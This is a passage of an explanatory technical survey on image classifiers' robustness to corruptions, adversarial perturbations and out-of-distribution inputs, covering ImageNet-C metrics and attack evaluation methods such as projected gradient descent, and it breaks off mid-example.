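# Corruption robustness, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

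## Three ways an image classifier fails

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and the best do about as well as people on some standard tests. Classifiers often do worse when fog or a cheap camera degrades the image, when an attacker alters it, or when it shows something that is not on the list. Researchers study these problems as corruption robustness, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, respectively. Each has its own definition and test images, so a model that scores well on one may score poorly on the others, or may not have been tested on them.

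### What a classifier computes

A picture enters the network as a long list of numbers, x, which record the colour and brightness of each pixel. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. As Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, explain, a layer normally combines its inputs using adjustable weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The last layer outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for a model with K classes. They can be of any size, positive or negative, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

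p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The predicted class, f(x), is the one with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the model's confidence.

Suppose a model has only the classes horse, dog and truck, and produces the logits 5, 3 and 1 for a picture. The softmax gives "horse" a probability of about 87%. If the horse logit rises from 5 to 7, the probability rises to 98%. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them can produce near-certainty. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed classes, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Even on familiar kinds of picture, a network trained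 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, had an average confidence of 80% on the test images it got wrong. Softmax confidence is therefore not the probability that a prediction is right, though it tends to be lower on mistakes.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss over many labelled pictures. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Developers then measure accuracy on pictures they held back. They normally split one collection at random into training and test sets, so that both come from the same probability distribution, D, over pairs of a picture x and its label y. The model's clean accuracy is the share of these ordinary test pictures that it labels correctly.

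A test of this kind cannot distinguish a good rule from a bad one that happens to work on D. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on test pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their locations. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token on the scan.

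### One photograph, three errors

A classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include horse, deer, dog and truck, might correctly label a photograph of a horse in a field.

Now let fog drift across the field. The horse is harder to make out but still recognisable, so the correct label is still "horse". Fog is a common corruption: it degrades the picture without anyone having chosen it to fool this model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average over such changes. Written as an error rather than an accuracy, it is:

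corruption error = average, over corruptions c drawn from C, of P[ f(c(x)) ≠ y ]

Here C is a distribution over corruptions, ideally matching how often each occurs in the real world, and P is the probability over pictures and labels drawn from D. A model can fail badly in one kind of fog and still have a low corruption error if that fog is rare.

Next, clear the fog and let an attacker add a small change δ to the pixel values. The rules allow any change whose size, ‖δ‖, is at most a perturbation budget ε, and the budget is meant to be small enough that the picture still plainly shows a horse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the usual definition of robust error:

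adversarial error = average, over (x, y) from D, of the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of 1[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

The bracket 1[…] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate δ for each picture. A picture counts as an error if at least one change within the budget produces a wrong label.

A classifier can perform much worse under worst-case changes to an image than under random ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one small network, deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel raised the error to 100%, while random noise of 0.1 left it at 0%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that the boundary where the predicted class changes is far from a picture in most random directions but very close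 in a few, and an attack searches for those few.

Finally, put a camel where the horse was. The model has no camel class, so every answer it can give is wrong. What it needs is a way to decline. A detector supplies one by computing a score s(x) of how familiar the picture looks and accepting the picture only if the score reaches a threshold t. If a share π of incoming pictures shows unknown classes, drawn from some distribution U, then:

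detection error = π · P_U[ s(x) ≥ t ] + (1 − π) · P_D[ s(x) < t ]

The left-hand term counts camels that the detector accepts, and the right-hand term counts horses that it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the model's confidence as s(x). Benchmarks usually avoid having to fix π, which nobody can know before a model is deployed.

| The picture | What the error measures | Is there a correct label? | What the model should do |
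|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in fog | Average over corruptions | Yes, "horse" | Answer |
| Horse with a deliberate change | Worst change within the budget | Yes, "horse" | Answer |
| Camel | Average over known and unknown classes | No | Decline |

Two further terms describe what has changed in these cases. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. In semantic shift, new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, which seems right, since a photo of a camel in fog shows both shifts. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list adversarial examples under covariate shift because the true label has not changed, although an attack, unlike fog,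 is tailored to the model.

In OOD detection, "out-of-distribution" usually means only the camel, although the term literally covers the foggy horse too, because neither comes from D. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) even counts pictures with covariate shift as in-distribution, because a classifier should be able to handle them. In high-risk uses such as medical imaging, some would rather have the model decline those too.

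The three problems entered deep learning at different times. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, after finding that changes too small to see could make AlexNet, then a leading network, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed these errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour and offered a fast way to generate attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper set up the detection problem, with standard tasks and measures; *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with the name "out-of-distribution detection". Research on corruptions such as blur and noise was scattered until 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich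 built a common benchmark from 15 corruptions at five strengths each. They complained that "robustness" had come to mean only adversarial robustness.

### Why a gain on one might carry over

One reason to expect transfer is that the failures may have a common cause. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including ones people would never notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robust if it still correlates after the worst allowed change to the image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the network classify clean images, but an attacker can alter it so that it indicates the wrong label.

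In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers altered each training picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every label in the new set looks wrong. Yet a new network trained only on this set did well on unaltered test pictures, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images). Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some resistance to attack.

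Geirhos and colleagues claim more broadly that many neural network failures, including those under noise and blur, result from relying on such shortcuts. In one of their examples, which resembles the camel error, standard networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, apparently because a few curves or strings are enough. On this view, a classifier that recognises horses by the fine texture of the coat is vulnerable to all three kinds of error. Fog hides the texture, an attacker alters it, and a camel may have enough of it to be labelled a horse. If training could make the network rely on the shape of the whole animal, all three kinds of error should become less common.

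It is now less certain how much of the adversarial problem this explains. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept that fragile features exist but distinguish them from what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots specific to one trained network. To find these bugs, they compared the attacked network with four others trained in the same way from different random starting points. An altered picture that fools the attacked network but none of the others probably does not exploit a feature of the data. When they deliberately built such pictures, random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label about 86% of the time. After the same changes, pictures from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

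They also repeated the companion experiment. When changes of up to 8/255 were allowed per pixel value, the network trained normally on the rebuilt pictures had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The gap is partly because the rebuilt pictures still contained fragile features. Still, fixing weaknesses specific to one network gives no obvious reason to expect better results on foggy pictures or pictures of camels.

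### Why the aims might conflict

Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness both require a classifier's output to stay the same when the image changes, while out-of-distribution detection requires some sign of the change. A network that has learned to ignore more changes may therefore keep less of the information useful for detection.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) illustrates the problem with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Both usually lie near zero, and the label depends, apart from a little noise, only on whether x₁ is positive. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores x₂. It gives the same output for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), although nothing like (1, 1000) occurred in training, so a detector that works from that output cannot tell the two inputs apart.

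Real networks can also give very different images the same output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run backwards. They held its logits fixed, took the rest of the information from other images, and ran the network backwards to produce new images. These looked like completely different things, but the network gave them all identical probabilities across 1,000 classes. Any detector that uses only the logits must therefore give them all the same score. A search-based version of the attack came close to the same result on a conventional network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't reward a network for using all the evidence about a class once some of it is enough.

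Training for robustness can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues took a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel value could alter its correct answer. They then changed images within that limit so that human labellers saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the labellers on 60% of the images from an automated attack and 12% of those made by hand, because it had learned to ignore changes that mattered. This is strong evidence for digits and very large pixel changes, but only suggestive for unknown classes, because the altered images moved from one known class to another.

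Improving detection may also make a classifier less robust. Many detectors are classifiers trained to spread their probability evenly over the known classes when shown examples of unknown things. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that as a model gets better at this, the lowest loss it can achieve on corrupted pictures of known classes rises, provided that the corrupted and unknown pictures are not too different for that family of models. When they are very different, the bound places no useful limit on the loss. The theorem is also about cross-entropy, which can rise without accuracy falling, because a model can become less confident about the foggy horse and still call it a horse. But Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped by around 15% under slight noise for some leading detectors. They report a training method that avoids the trade-off by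 using separate measures of uncertainty for the two tasks, so the conflict does not seem inevitable.

The aims do not contradict each other. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish nuisance changes, which leave the true label alone, from semantic changes, which alter it. A perfect classifier would ignore every nuisance change and respond to every semantic one, but the networks we can train may not be able to separate the two. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that standard classifiers have trouble telling an altered picture of a known class from a picture of an unknown one. *TASTE* (2026), which tests detectors on new classes, corruptions and attacks together, finds that their performance varies substantially across types of shift.

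Experiments are needed to determine whether the three problems share a common cause or conflict with one another. The test is whether a training method that lowers one of the three errors also lowers the other two, raises them or leaves them unchanged. The answer may differ between pairs of problems, and within a pair it may depend on which error the method lowers.

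## Measuring accuracy on corrupted images

Nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in the real world, so researchers estimate corruption error with a fixed list of artificial corruptions and weight them equally. The usual list comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The procedure on ImageNet-C

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation pictures that developers keep out of training. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply 15 corruptions to them, in four groups:

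| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarging a small picture, lossy compression |

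Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels, from barely noticeable to severe. This gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the programs add random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

The tester records a trained classifier's error on the clean images and on each of the 75 corrupted copies. The classifier should not have trained on the 15 test corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow extra training images, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. They supply four separate corruptions for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

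The official pictures are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Some researchers generate the corruptions in memory instead, which skips the compression and can change the results. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend the saved files, which give every tester identical pictures.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

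The 75 error rates need a summary. Let E(s, c) be the tested model's error at severity s of corruption c, and A(s, c) the error of AlexNet, the early network that serves as a baseline. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. A second score measures how much accuracy the model loses compared with its own clean performance:

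relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E_clean)] / [sum over s of (A(s, c) − A_clean)]

Relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 corruptions. Authors usually give all these ratios as percentages.

Here are some invented error rates for fog, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
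| Model A | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 60 | 240 |
| Model B | 20 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 210 |

Model A's corruption error is 240/350, or 69%, and model B's is 210/350, or 60%. The relative version first subtracts five times each model's clean error from its total, which leaves 150 for AlexNet, 90 for model A and 110 for model B. The relative corruption errors are therefore 60% for A and 73% for B. If fog were the only corruption in the benchmark, these percentages would also be the models' mCE and relative mCE. Model B would then have the better mCE because it labels more foggy pictures correctly, while model A would have the better relative mCE because fog raises its error less.

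The same reversal happens with real networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 share a design but have 18 and 50 layers. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 84.7% for ResNet-18 and 76.7% for ResNet-50, but relative mCEs of 103.9% and 105.0%. They concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general. Some later designs improved on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

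mCE is a better guide than relative mCE for choosing a model, because users care how many pictures the model classifies correctly. Relative mCE can improve simply because a model has become worse on clean pictures. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) includes a network trained on pictures that another network had distorted to make them hard to classify. Its mCE fell from 82.4% to 78.3%, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 60.3%. The gap between its clean and corrupted error shrank from roughly 40 points to 22, mostly because its clean error rose. Its error on the weather group also rose, from 53.1% to 58.8%, even though its mCE improved.

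Average accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on individual corruptions changes a lot. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. TDA, an existing method for adjusting CLIP during testing, changed its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 25.8%. But accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 13.0% to 9.6%, and accuracy on pixelated pictures rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Publishing all 15 results alongside the average is useful because someone installing a camera in a dark warehouse, for example, would want to know about the drop under noise.

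### Choosing a score and a test set

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. As a result, cutting a model's error by one percentage point lowers its CE by about 1.8 points for brightness but only about 1.1 for impulse noise.

mCE is also easy to misread because it is measured relative to AlexNet's errors. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its plain average error rate on the corrupted pictures is about 61%. This average comes from multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates.

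*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by reporting plain accuracy, averaged over corruption types and severities. Its public leaderboard is mainly about adversarial attacks but has a section for corruptions. Plain accuracy is easier to understand and does not depend on an old network, but mCE is needed to compare with most earlier ImageNet-C results. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average error and mCE. This seems the best practice, since both come from the same 75 measurements.

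Authors also use the name "mCE" for other measures. On the smaller CIFAR images, it usually means the average error, without dividing by AlexNet's. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) uses it that way for CIFAR-10-C and a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. *From Code to Field* (2025), a study of diseased mango leaves, divides by ResNet-101's errors instead. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) averages over 19 corruptions, so its test includes types intended for tuning.

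Papers also test at different severities. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests only at severity 5, a common practice in its field. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Neither paper's scores can be compared directly with a standard mCE.

The full ImageNet-C is slow to run, so early experiments can use the faster CIFAR-10-C instead. It applies the same 15 corruptions, at five severities, to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These are only 32 by 32 pixels, so promising results still need to be checked on larger images.

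None of these tests shows whether a model's answers are stable from one moment to the next. For that Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, which turns each validation picture into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time; in others it tilts, brightens or gathers snow. There are ten such perturbations. For perturbation p, the flip probability FP(p) is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class differs:

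FP(p) = average, over sequences and frames j ≥ 2, of 1[ f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) ]

Noise has no natural order in time, so the prediction for each frame in a noise sequence is compared with the prediction for the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability, FP(p), by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate. For example, if a model's prediction changes in 3 of 30 pairs of frames, its flip probability is 10%, and if AlexNet's is 20%, the model's flip rate is 50%.

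ResNet-18 changed its prediction between 15.6% of neighbouring frames when the image's scale varied slightly. Its mean flip rate was higher than that of VGG-19, an older design (72.8% against 66.9%), even though its mCE was lower (84.7% against 88.9%). Stability is therefore a separate property from accuracy under corruption. A classifier that gave every image the same label would never flip, so a flip rate means little without an accuracy figure.

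### Does training on one corruption help with others?

The rule against training on the test corruptions matters because training on a few of them does not generally teach a network to handle the rest. In an appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained several ResNet-50 networks on one or a few of the ImageNet-C corruptions, choosing a corruption and severity at random for each image. Some robustness carried over to other corruptions, but overall the networks were robust only to those they had trained on.

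Later work helps explain the exceptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained a separate network on each of the 15 corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They define a network's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on the corrupted pictures divided by its clean accuracy. Let G(a→b) be the amount by which training on corruption a raises robustness to corruption b, compared with a network trained only on clean pictures. The overlapping score is then

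O(a, b) = max{ 0, ½ · [ G(a→b) / G(b→b) + G(b→a) / G(a→a) ] }

If training on fog improves robustness to contrast changes half as much as training on contrast changes does, and vice versa, the score is 0.5. The score is 1 for a corruption paired with itself, and 0 if training on either corruption does not improve robustness to the other.

The three kinds of noise overlapped heavily, as did the broader group of corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). Two quite different network designs gave very similar results, which suggests that the pattern comes largely from the corruptions themselves.

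Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that transfer depends on how similar the training and test changes look to a network. They represent any change t to a picture by the average shift it causes in a trained network's last hidden layer, φ(t). The distance from a training method to a test corruption is then

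d = min, over sampled training changes a, of ‖ φ(a) − average of φ(c) ‖

where the average is over random instances of the corruption c. The formula takes the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When the researchers trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

A further experiment tested all 512 combinations of nine simple training changes, such as rotation and shifts in colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between test error and a combination's distance from the corruption exceeded 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption generally did better on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary pictures.

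These results limit the scope of what Taori and colleagues found but do not overturn it. Training on one type of noise is likely to help with another type, but much less likely to help with fog. The results also expose a weakness in the no-training rule.

### When training resembles the test

A developer can exclude all 15 test corruptions from training and still train on image changes that look like them. In one small experiment, Mintun and colleagues tested networks on motion blur after training them without it. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour changes did not. The geometric training overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur.

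To measure how much this inflates scores, they built ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the C. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those of ImageNet-C, among them sparkles and a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture. They also adjusted the severities so that a normally trained network would find the two benchmarks about equally hard. The table gives plain average errors for ResNet-50, in per cent:

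| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of simple changes) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs redrawn in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment (pictures distorted by a neural network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

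Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage on ImageNet-C-bar, as one would expect of a method that trains on noise. DeepAugment and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, each keep more than half of their gain. DeepAugment's gains are less exact because its network had somewhat different training settings. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on ImageNet-C-bar, and three of them did better on it, so the new benchmark isn't simply harder.

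This benchmark isn't a definitive test either. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the baseline's 57.4%. Mintun and colleagues sensibly conclude that 15 corruptions are a very small sample, and that researchers need held-out corruption types just as they need held-out images. The four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

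A method that lowers error on ImageNet-C can still fail to lower it on other corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that favours the early parts of a network whose output changes least when a picture is corrupted. Adding it to AugMix lowered mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1%, but mCE on ImageNet-C-bar rose slightly, from 74.8% to 75.4%. With some other networks the method improved both, so a reader cannot tell from an ImageNet-C result alone whether the method also helped on ImageNet-C-bar.

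Overlap between the test corruptions distorts results in another way, because a single skill can count several times. Laugros and colleagues put the eight corruptions with the most overlap (all the noises, all the blurs and pixelation) in one group and the other seven in a second. ANT, a method that trains on noise designed to be difficult, lowered the average CE by 21 points in the first group and by only 5 in the second. The gain is about 13.5 points over all 15 corruptions, but it would be 7 if the first group counted as a single corruption. Counting the group that way is too harsh, since the eight do not overlap completely, but the difference gives an idea of how much the choice of corruptions matters.

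ImageNet-C also misses some kinds of corruption. Laugros and colleagues found two simple changes that did not overlap with any of its corruptions: a border of one shade around the picture, and a plain square covering part of it. DeepAugment, which did best on ImageNet-C among the methods they tested, was worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both. Its CE was 60% for borders and 72% for squares, compared with 53% and 63% for the ResNet-50.

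A better choice of corruptions might make the test more useful. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to naturally occurring changes much better than others, and introduced selections that predict it better than existing benchmarks. In 2022, Croce and colleagues added a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-3DCC, to their ImageNet leaderboard. It uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene to make the corruptions more realistic. For now, a gain on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC is much better evidence of robustness than a larger gain on ImageNet-C alone.

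### Where current models stand

The lowest ImageNet-C score published for a model that stays fixed during testing appears to be 19.6, from *DINOv3* (2025). DINOv3 is a network with 7 billion weights, trained on unlabeled images. For this test, its developers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using ordinary ImageNet images. On the same test, PEcore, which was trained on captioned images, scored 22.7, and the earlier DINOv2 scored 24.1.

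These figures are probably AlexNet-normalised mCEs. If so, DINOv3 mislabels only about 15% of corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of clean ones. A model with the same clean error that was unaffected by corruption would still have an mCE of about 15, because mCE divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, which are below 100%. The best models are therefore approaching the limit of what ImageNet-C can measure, at least on average. If DINOv3's 19.6 is instead a plain error rate, corruption still raises its error by about 8 points.

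Comparisons with older leaderboards need care. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, an archived leaderboard for fixed models, lists DINOv2 with an mCE of 28.2%, not 24.1%, so the test conditions probably differed. DINOv3's developers used 512-by-512-pixel images, for instance, while many ImageNet-C results use 224 by 224. According to the leaderboard, another high-ranking model was trained on image changes that overlap with those in the test. Such differences are far too small to explain the progress since ResNet-50's 76.7%.

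Smaller networks still do much worse. In their 2026 experiments, Yang, Shi and colleagues lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a fairly modern network, from 53.6% to 50.7%. Its error on ImageNet-C-bar fell from 53.1% to 50.1%, but its clean accuracy also dropped by about one point.

Models that adapt at test time should be listed separately, because they adjust themselves using the corrupted test pictures, though without the labels, which gives them information about the corruption that a fixed model never has. The simplest method recalculates the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. According to HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C*, this alone lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. Letting the network also learn from its own predictions lowers it to 50.5%. Adapting this way requires no new photographs, but it does require a supply of pictures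 with similar damage, which a user with one blurred photograph does not have.

The best entry in the archived *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C* is a large network from 2021, with an mCE of 22%. Newer results are hard to compare with it because many use only the highest severity. In 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods at that severity, and the most accurate, combined with their own training method, labelled 44.2% of the images correctly. That figure covers only the most severely corrupted fifth of the benchmark, and there is no simple way to convert it to an mCE.

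## Measuring accuracy under deliberate attack

Every tester can use the same ImageNet-C pictures, because corruptions such as fog do not depend on the model. Attacks have to be tailored to the model, since a change that makes one network classify a horse as a dog may have no effect on another. A tester therefore has to search for harmful changes separately for every model and every picture. A weak search misses some of these changes and overstates the model's accuracy under attack, and many published defences have looked strong for this reason.

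### Setting the rules of the attack

The tester first sets a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In a white-box test, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or prepare an attack on a substitute network that may also work on the target. Measured accuracy can differ greatly between the two. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against the weaker black-box ones. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, which is the cautious choice because a model's details can leak.

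The allowed changes are usually all those within a perturbation budget ε. RobustBench has these standard budgets:

| Images | Norm | ε | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | Move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | Move every colour value by about 2.3 steps, or a single one by half its range, or anything of the same total length |
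| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | Move every colour value by up to 4 steps |

Croce and colleagues took their attack budgets (ε) from earlier research. Two results are comparable only if they use the same budget, because robust accuracy falls quickly as ε grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at ε = 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255.

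Once the rules are fixed, the tester attacks each picture that the model labels correctly and counts how many the model still labels correctly. If a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures right and the attacks make it mislabel 3,000 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. The 1,000 pictures it got wrong at the start also count as failures, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

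### Why nobody can compute the exact figure

Robust accuracy requires the right answer under every allowed change. With changes of up to 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number values, which gives about 10^3780 possible pictures. Some exact methods avoid trying every picture, but they do not scale to the networks people use. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow.

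An attack tries only some of the allowed changes to an image. If one produces a wrong label, the classifier is not robust on that image, but if none does, a better attack might still find one that does. The share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

Certified methods provide a lower bound. A simple one passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It starts with the range within which the attacker may move each pixel value, works out the range of outputs that each layer could then produce, and ends with a range for each logit. If the lowest possible "horse" logit is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer. These ranges are usually wider than anything an attacker could really achieve, so the method fails to certify many pictures that are in fact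 safe. The true figure lies between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks can be very close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained for certification. With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The gap is much wider for most networks, especially those not trained for certification. RobustBench therefore reports only the upper bound, which is usually closer to the true robust accuracy.

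A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review of the field with a set of testing tools, reports that a recent benchmark revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original picture or a random point within the budget and repeats one step many times. For an ℓ∞ budget, the step is

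x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ]

L is the model's loss for the correct label y. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attack keeps only the sign, plus or minus, and moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings back any value that has gone outside the budget or the range of valid colours. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name, which comes from the general method for minimising a function.)

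Here is one step on four invented pixel values, on the scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 4:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 120 | 64 | 200 | 253 |
| Allowed range | 112–128 | 56–72 | 192–208 | 245–255 |
| Random starting point | 126 | 61 | 200 | 254 |
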